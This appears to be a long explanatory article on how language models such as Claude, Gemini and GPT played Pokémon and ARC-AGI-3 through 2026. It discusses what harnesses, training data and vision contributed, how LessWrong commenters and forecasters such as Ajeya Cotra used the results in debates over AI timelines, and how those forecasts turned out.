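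Besides walkthroughs, models may have learned from records of earlier runs. When Bradshaw reported Anthropic's FireRed win in June 2026, he wrote that for the first time there was some reason to suspect that previous runs had entered the training data, but not enough information to be confident either way. Such records could help more than a walkthrough because they can show which buttons a model pressed at a given screen and what happened next. A month earlier, a reader had asked whether Opus 4.7 had been specially trained for Pokémon. Someone replied that Anthropic would have done this sooner, and that the improvement was the same kind as earlier ones. This argument is fair for Opus 4.7, which followed a year of slow gains, but weaker for Fable 5, which succeeded with much less help.

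### If the model can't see

The friend also wrote in May 2026 that vision had been the main bottleneck in the weaker harnesses, and that reading pixelated graphics is arguably a separate ability from general reasoning. If he is right, Claude's long failures are weaker evidence of bad planning than they seemed in 2025. An office assistant that works on documents doesn't need to recognize objects in pixelated graphics, such as floor switches.

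But the models also ignored things they could see. Claude passed the tree at Erika's gym while looking for something else, and by one viewer's account Opus 4.6 described the unusual tile in Victory Road and then dismissed it. Better vision alone would not have fixed these mistakes. The friend himself added that vision seems connected to navigation, which he considered a much more direct part of intelligence. So we can't set aside the visual failures and treat the rest as a clean measure of planning.

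Games without images avoid some of this difficulty. One commenter on the Opus 4.5 post had language models play each other at Warhammer, a tabletop war game. Microsoft's Copilot placed units impossibly close together, even though it had the map as coordinates, and ignored pieces it had placed itself. DeepSeek's model claimed it could make shots that were clearly too long under rules it knew. These are anecdotes about unspecified versions of two models, but the mistakes resemble Claude's and can't be caused by trouble reading pixel art.

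### Training on games

A program can beat Pokémon Red without any general ability. In March 2025, *Beating Pokemon Red with RL and <10M Parameters* (2025) announced a neural network that could finish the game. The network had fewer than 10 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so it was tiny compared with a language model. It learned through reinforcement learning, in which a program plays repeatedly and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards.

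This took a lot of human help. A commenter on the announcement objected that the reward for some critical areas, such as the Safari Zone, seemed to encode knowledge of the game, which "smuggles in" outside intelligence. The game is also hard for reinforcement learning. *Pokemon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which describes a simple baseline agent, notes that such agents made tens of thousands of decisions per attempt and completed only a small fraction of the game. Still, the network's win means we can learn little about general ability from a finished game unless we also know how the player was trained.

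Commenters on Bradshaw's first post argued about what would happen if AI companies trained language models on Pokémon. One thought the game would make an excellent training signal, because Claude was bad at it but not hopeless. Another replied that such a model would learn to solve Pokémon but wouldn't necessarily gain executive function, and that programming was better practice because it demands many different solutions.

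The first commenter said they had meant many games of the same type, with obstacles in a large open world, things to carry and a few possible actions at each point. The sceptic doubted that enough of these existed, since each Pokémon game costs a lot to make. The first commenter replied that a program could generate unlimited games, because they would not have to be fun or look good, but admitted that earlier attempts to train on unlimited generated games hadn't worked that well. They thought Pokémon-like games might work better because a player who gets stuck can go back and try again, which rewards remembering what failed and making a new plan.

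Neither side could cite a test of whether the skill carries over. A third commenter described how to run such a test by training a model on a variety of games, then giving it a new game with no training specific to it. Success would show that the skill carries over at least to other games. Showing that it carries over to booking a restaurant or running a project would require a further test.

### Programming and play

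While Opus 4.5 was stuck in Silph Co. in December 2025, programmers were relying on it for serious work. One of them commented on the friend's notes that the model could write a thousand lines of good code in a day with some feedback and review. A model with no executive function should not have been able to do this.

The commenter's first explanation was that Claude had never been strong with images, which programming hardly requires. The second was that Opus 4.5 "lives and dies by giant piles of Markdown files", plain text documents in which it writes down plans and findings. In a software project, much of what the model needs to know is already in text it can reread, while in Pokémon it has to turn what it sees into notes first.

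The third part of the explanation was occasional human help. The programmer read Claude's files, made small corrections and let it continue. On the stream, nobody told Claude that the strange rug was the elevator. The friend had guessed in March 2025 that hourly guidance would make a huge difference, and the programmer's experience fits that guess, though on a different task.

Another explanation is training. In the March 2025 discussion, one commenter thought it fair to compare Claude with people who play video games, because we compare its code with that of programmers. Another replied that companies train models on coding before anyone makes that comparison. If training accounts for most of the gap, poor play at Pokémon is weak evidence about tasks that companies train models for, but it may predict poor performance on tasks they don't.

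Nobody has measured how much each of these contributes, and they could all be true. The weaknesses seen in Pokémon also seem to appear in other tasks. A commenter who had worked on Terminal-Bench, which tests how well models carry out tasks on a computer's command line, had seen agents act less rationally under deadline pressure. The commenter compared this to Claude becoming obsessed with a nearby goal and neglecting the steps in between.

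Progress at Pokémon and progress at other tasks did not always go together. When Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, it advertised the model's much better use of memory files, citing a "Navigation Guide" the model wrote while playing Pokémon. But Opus 4 got no further in the game than Claude 3.7 Sonnet had, which Bradshaw called a surprising failure.

### Games the models have not seen

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, avoids several of these problems. Its small two-dimensional puzzle games come with no instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize keeps some of the games hidden so that models can't memorise them. Models receive each frame as text, which removes most of the difficulty with pixel art. ARC Prize scores a model by how many actions it needs compared with people, so a model that finishes a game by trying everything scores badly.

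At first, models that could beat Pokémon did very badly on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 4.7, which won Pokémon Red in May 2026, scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol beat FireRed with a vision-only harness but scored 7.8% in July. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% later that month, when Sol's score was the second best. Taken at face value, these scores mean a model can finish a famous game lasting many hours and still be poor at learning a simple new one.

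The harness explains part of the contrast. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders reported that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. When they kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. They estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48%. A model's results in Pokémon and ARC-AGI-3 are therefore not comparable if the Pokémon harness preserves its plans and the ARC-AGI-3 harness discards them.

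Help designed for one game may be useless in another. The Decoder reported that, in a test with Duke University, Opus 4.6 with a hand-made harness scored 97.1% in a familiar environment and 0% in an unfamiliar one. NVIDIA (2026) later raised Opus 5's score from about 30% to 100% with an agent system that it described as general-purpose.

By autumn, the low scores were out of date for the strongest models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2 in November 2026. Faisal (2026) noted in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra got its perfect score with a "provider adapter", a harness that preserves the model's reasoning much as Bigio and Sanders had recommended. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 99.9% with the adapter and 62.7% with the standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Even the lower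 figure was about twice Opus 5's July score. Many smaller or cheaper models remained far behind, including Grok 4.7 at 10.05%.

With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human on 96% of levels, so it did not succeed by brute force. It wrote down each game's rules in a compact notation of its own and used these notes to plan. This is strong evidence that the best models of late 2026 can learn a new game without a walkthrough, which nobody could establish from Pokémon Red.

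Models have also beaten unfamiliar games outside the benchmark. OpenAI cites a demonstration by Ethan Mollick in which GPT-5.6 Sol completed a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. The model could not have memorised that challenge, although it may have known a good deal about the first Slay the Spire.

ARC-AGI-3 can't replace Pokémon as a test of long tasks, however. ARC Prize points out that the benchmark's games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike much of the real world. The games are also short. Human testers attempted about nine in a 90-minute session. A model can still fill its context window while playing one, so the games test memory to some extent, but much less than Pokémon does, where the player may need to go back for a set of gold teeth it passed weeks earlier.

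## How the posts were used in the argument over AI timelines

Bradshaw ended *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* by discussing AI timelines, the forecasts of when AI will match people at most cognitive work. In March 2025, some LessWrong readers expected such a system, which they call artificial general intelligence (AGI), within two years. Bradshaw wrote that Claude's play didn't prove them wrong, but he felt their forecast would need "some new paradigm" to come true.

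Bradshaw took the idea of "unhobbling" from *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He used the word to mean getting from the brilliant short-term thinking that models already have to the executive function an agent needs. He credited Aschenbrenner with predicting reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. But he thought the models were still far from unhobbled after six months of incredible progress.

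His friend added that the average squirrel is better than most language models at pursuing goals and keeping a grip on reality, so these can't be skills that only exceptional humans have. This comparison is little help in predicting when AI will acquire them, since computers mastered chess long before they could do many things that any squirrel can. The friend also argued that if a model needs human guidance only once an hour, one employee could supervise ten bad AIs, and about nine people would lose their jobs even though nobody had solved executive function.

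Commenters drew opposite conclusions from the same footage. One called it "convincing evidence LLMs are far from AGI". This commenter expected many people to publicly change their minds once some company's model beat the game, even though the training data would by then include advice on how a model should beat Pokémon and the harness would keep the model on track. Another thought language models were one algorithmic improvement away from executive function, arguing that they had been poor at careful reasoning until reinforcement learning on maths problems began to work, and that Claude might just lack training in when to reconsider a goal. Someone replied that the missing insight could take one year or more than ten, and that there was no evidence to settle which.

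Another commenter had doubted in 2024 that more thinking time would help models much, and later learned that OpenAI already had it working. They therefore suspected that the leading companies might have an unreleased solution to this problem too. The suspicion was reasonable given that experience, but someone could use the same reasoning to excuse almost any public failure.

### Who cited the posts, and for what

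LessWrong lists sixteen links to the March post from the rest of 2025, nine of them in comments. People mentioned the stream more widely, often without Bradshaw's analysis.

In *A Bear Case*, an essay published the same month, Thane Ruthenis argued that none of the known ways of improving language models would lead to AGI. He thought real agency meant staying on target when a task grows far beyond the patterns a model has memorised. As evidence, he cited software agents that break down in complex codebases and game-playing agents that escape loops only by accident. He guessed that AGI was 5 to 15 years away and would need a few more insights.

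Bradshaw's post came up in the discussion after the essay, whose argument did not rely on it. Ruthenis predicted that by the end of 2025 no model would play games like Pokémon competently without having trained to do so, using only skills carried over from its general training and from maths and programming. He was 95% confident of this if his overall view was right, and 80% confident of the overall view, for a combined 76%. When a reader asked whether he had seen Bradshaw's post, he said it was what he had in mind and used it to show what would not count as success, since he had meant competent play, not Claude's embarrassing performance so far.

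Another commenter on the essay asked why anyone would think Pokémon was "AGI-complete", meaning that only an AGI could do it. Someone else pointed out that people had made the same mistake about chess and the Turing test. A model could pass some of Ruthenis's tests without being an AGI, so failing them is more informative than passing them.

Ruthenis's prediction was right about Claude, since Opus 4.5 spent the last weeks of 2025 lost in Silph Co. GPT-5.1 came closest to proving him wrong by finishing Crystal with a fairly minimal harness, though OpenAI has not published enough about its training to show that the model had not been trained to play games. But six months after his deadline, Fable 5 finished FireRed from screenshots alone. Ruthenis also wrote that AI solving mathematics might invalidate the rest of his predictions, an exception that now matters more than the Pokémon forecast.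 By August 2026, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples.

People who expected AGI soon also cited the March post. Benjamin Todd, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, linked to it in April 2025 when he argued that AGI could arrive by 2030. In the discussion that followed, he agreed with a reader that current models were limited most by their inability to act as agents. He expected better perception and fewer silly reasoning mistakes to help. Ruthenis agreed that models lacked this ability but did not expect ordinary progress to supply it.

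### Pokémon against METR's curve

The same spring, a finding that seemed to support the opposite conclusion entered the debate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that models' "50% time horizon" was growing exponentially. This horizon is an estimate of how long a task a model can handle, measured by the time the task takes a person. A horizon of five hours means the model should succeed at about half of the programming tasks that would take five hours for an expert unfamiliar with the project.

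In January 2026, Opus 4.5 had the longest reported horizon, 4 hours 49 minutes, according to Planned Obsolescence (2026), the blog of the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. Her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March she thought that forecast was clearly too low.

Opus 4.5 spent weeks in Silph Co. while it held the record on METR's tasks. The two results are compatible because those tasks are mostly programming, where the model works in text, and because a typical time is a poor guide to how long a model can stay stuck when it fails. Ruthenis suspected that METR's tasks were unrealistically clean, with little room for error, and found that METR itself listed systematic differences from real work.

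One LessWrong commenter doubted that AGI would come before 2030. If it were that close, the commenter wrote, Claude would probably be better at Pokémon. METR's curve would also look different, since the commenter did not think the length of a task should be what holds a model back. Another commenter replied that Claude's trend at Pokémon was clearly upward and asked how fast it should rise if AGI were near, and whether a model should beat the game in six months, a year, or two years. This was the right question, because without an answer either side could claim almost any result as support. A model with a lot of help went on to beat the game within weeks, while Claude took more than a year.

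### How new results moved people

Gemini finished Pokémon Blue on 2 May 2025. Under Bradshaw's report of the win, a commenter argued that it showed how AI agency would probably develop, with developers solving one narrow problem after another and the resulting skill being specific to each goal. The commenter found this reassuring because such agency would be unlikely to produce a general agent with dangerous aims of its own. The argument fits Gemini's first run, when the developer added tools as problems came up, much better than it fits the later runs with lighter harnesses.

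Later that month, Bradshaw reported that Claude Opus 4 had stalled at three badges, like its predecessor. One commenter took this as support for longer timelines. They thought it might roughly cancel the effect of AlphaEvolve, a Google system for discovering algorithms that they had been unsure how to interpret, but expected METR's upcoming evaluation to be more informative. Another reader had assumed that Anthropic was training its models on Pokémon and had expected Opus 4 to get through the game with little difficulty.

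Others found the stall less surprising. They pointed out that Claude's score on a test of visual reasoning had risen by about 4.6 points before 3.7 Sonnet's big advance, but by only about 1.5 points between 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4. If poor vision held Claude back, the stall was weak evidence about its ability to plan. Opus 4.7 finally got through Victory Road when it could see the switches, which partly supports this explanation.

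In July 2025, participants in a long LessWrong debate about short timelines discussed the stream again. One found Claude's play impressive because nobody had trained it for anything similar, and expected companies to start including such tasks in training soon. An opponent answered that language models are supposed to be general agents, so people should judge them on exactly the tasks they weren't trained for. The opponent added that written records of people playing Pokémon were probably in the training data anyway, and that the models of 2022 had seemed sensible enough that one might have expected their successors to beat the game within three years.

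A third participant thought it was too early to judge, because reinforcement learning on tasks that involve tools had only started to work in late 2024. They expected the models of 2026 to give a reasonable first look at what the method could do, and the models of 2027 to give a clear one. The record since then fits this view best, because Claude's successes came in 2026. But companies reveal too little about training for outsiders to know how much of the improvement came from this method.

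One debater also said they would move significantly toward longer timelines if language models still played games below a child's level at the end of 2025. They no longer counted Pokémon, because developers had tuned harnesses for it and a company could train a model on it. This was a better test than most in the debate, but it had a fixed date. The best models went from very low to near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games during 2026, so anyone who lengthened their timelines at the end of 2025 would have done so shortly before that improvement.

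### In the press and later posts

Journalists used the posts mainly to explain the streams. TechRadar's *Google Gemini and Claude are competing on Twitch* (2025) recommended Bradshaw's comparison of Gemini and Claude as a "brilliant analysis" and called him an AI expert. It also quoted the friend's mistaken claim about random button presses and attributed it to a Reddit user.

By early 2026, some LessWrong writers trusted the Claude stream more than the rival ones. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up*, published two months after the friend's notes on that model, called the stream the best test of underlying progress in language models because other projects gave their models more help. It also reported that many of the friend's conclusions were already out of date. A commenter on *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* made a more modest case. The commenter argued that someone who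 played Pokémon as a child already knows how hard each part is, and so is less likely to judge the difficulty by whether the model succeeds, as people easily do with an unfamiliar task. The game could therefore inform that person's intuitions even without any statistical power.

### The 2025 forecasts

Several people made forecasts that can be checked. One commenter on the March post predicted that a model would finish Pokémon Red in less than three months, and that everyone who had lengthened their timelines because of the stream would have to change them again. The commenter believed that companies had spent only a few million dollars on reinforcement learning so far and would soon spend far more. Gemini finished the nearly identical Pokémon Blue within two months, which matches the forecast on timing. But much of its success was due to the harness, so the result gave disappointed readers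 less reason to change their minds than the commenter had expected.

Early forecasts about Claude itself were too optimistic. The forecasting site Metaculus opened the question *When will Claude Plays Pokemon beat the first Pokémon game?* on 11 March 2025. With only five people forecasting, the early median was 13 July, and they gave a 4.9% chance that Claude would take until after the end of the year. Once eight people had made forecasts, Metaculus showed an estimate beyond the end of 2025. Claude won in May 2026, ten months after the early median date.

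In a comment on *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon*, a regular viewer who had given the forecasters progress reports and personal impressions took part of the blame. The viewer said the 2026 version of the question went much better, and that from February onward forecasters mostly expected a win in May or June. But Claude was much further through the game by February, which made the forecast easier.

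A third forecast turned into a dispute about what counts as help. *Will an LLM become a Pokèmon Master by the end of 2025?* (2025) was a question on Manifold, a site where people bet play money. Its rules banned training on video games, banned help aimed at a particular obstacle during a run, and allowed only "minimal" help from ordinary programs. The question's creator already considered Claude's pathfinder slightly unfair and wrote that something about twice as bad might not count.

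When Gemini won in May, Bradshaw argued that the run should not count because the developer had changed the harness substantially along the way, including by adding a second copy of Gemini with instructions for solving boulder puzzles. The creator agreed. Gemini's second run had the same helper from the start, and the creator accepted that run because a language model was still making the decisions.

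The dispute over Gemini's minimap was harder to settle. A viewer, MrCheeze, rejected the estimate that it helped less than twice as much as Claude's pathfinder, and put the figure at about 100 times. MrCheeze also argued that no current model could get through the Safari Zone without such a map, because wandering more or less at random would never work there. Bradshaw replied that the map only filled in as Gemini explored, so it was arguably a kind of notes, which the rules allowed. He also thought Claude might get through the Safari Zone by writing down the paths it had tried.

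The creator resolved the question as yes on 10 June 2025, after calling the run "on the edge". Some months later, Opus 4.5 got through the Safari Zone using its notes, without such a map, much as Bradshaw had suggested. MrCheeze may still have been right about the models of June 2025.

The creator concluded that Pokémon was not a particularly good benchmark, because developers were already working toward the score in ways that made it less informative about the models. The creator still thought language models had improved a lot since the time when it was unclear whether one could solve a sudoku.

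Two days later, another Manifold question, *Will an LLM other than Claude beat Pokémon Red before Claude does?*, also resolved yes. The optimists of 2025 were right about models whose harness gave them a lot of help, but wrong about Claude with a harness that gave it little.

### As well as a ten-year-old

In January 2026, Cotra gave an 80% chance that by the end of the year an AI would play Pokémon, or a similarly difficult game, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old, with no special training for the game and no more help than the Claude stream provided. In August, Planned Obsolescence counted this as already achieved, citing the wins by Opus 4.7 and Fable 5.

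Cotra wrote that Opus 4.7 took about 112,000 steps over several months, which looks wrong. According to *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon*, Opus 4.5 spent that long in the Cinnabar Mansion alone. Bradshaw gives 325 hours for Opus 4.7's whole run, or about two weeks without a break. The mistake makes little difference to Cotra's assessment, because Fable 5's 50 hours are much closer to the time a child would take.

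Cotra had no measured time for ten-year-olds but judged that 50 hours was not far off. She then compared the computing involved, putting a child's brain at about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and a leading model at about 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations per token. On these figures, Fable 5 would have to process 2,500 tokens a second to use as much computing as the child. It surely writes far fewer, but it also has to read its notes and screenshots, and Anthropic did not publish a total. The comparison also leaves out the computing used in training. Cotra is interested in games because they show how well a model learns as it plays, but a model that already knows the walkthrough has less to learn. Her forecast was probably right about the result, but it is less clear that Fable 5 learned the game as a child would.

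She tried to avoid this problem in her harder forecast. She gave a 20% chance that a model not trained on guides to Slay the Spire 2 would match a top player with 50 hours of practice at the game. By August no model had done so. In one project with a harness built for the game, agents won 6 of 10 runs at the lowest difficulty and none of the 21 runs played two levels higher.

### Gradual gains and longer real tasks

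In May 2026 the friend wrote that "step changes have finally accumulated to the point of victory". *On getting unstuck* drew the same conclusion from the run. The friend, who described himself as having a "long timelines prior", also admitted that Claude's play had made him revise some of his expectations.

Claude finished Pokémon without an obvious new paradigm, and nobody has identified a single algorithmic advance that gave it executive function. Neither side had quite expected this in March 2025. But Bradshaw's original claim was about AGI within two years, a period that ends in March 2027, and a win at Pokémon doesn't refute it.

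One of Cotra's other forecasts is closer to the kind of long task that people wanted Pokémon to represent. She had given an 80% chance that by the end of 2026 an AI could organise a birthday party for about 20 children, including the invitations, replies, food, decorations and budget. In August she called the result unclear. AI seemed to have every necessary skill, but she could not find a documented case of an AI doing the whole job. She thought it might be possible for someone willing to put more into the setup than a children's party would justify.

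She had given a wedding for 100 guests a 20% chance, and it was still "very clearly far from" achieved. She expected weak reliability and judgement to cause serious trouble in a project of that size, which is close to what the friend had said about Claude in Mt. Moon.

Her forecasts for mathematics had meanwhile been much too cautious, and across all her categories AI was reaching the milestones about 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She did not automatically raise her estimates for more extreme developments, such as the full automation of AI research, because she had chosen her milestones partly for being easy to specify, and tasks that are easy to specify are also easier for AI.
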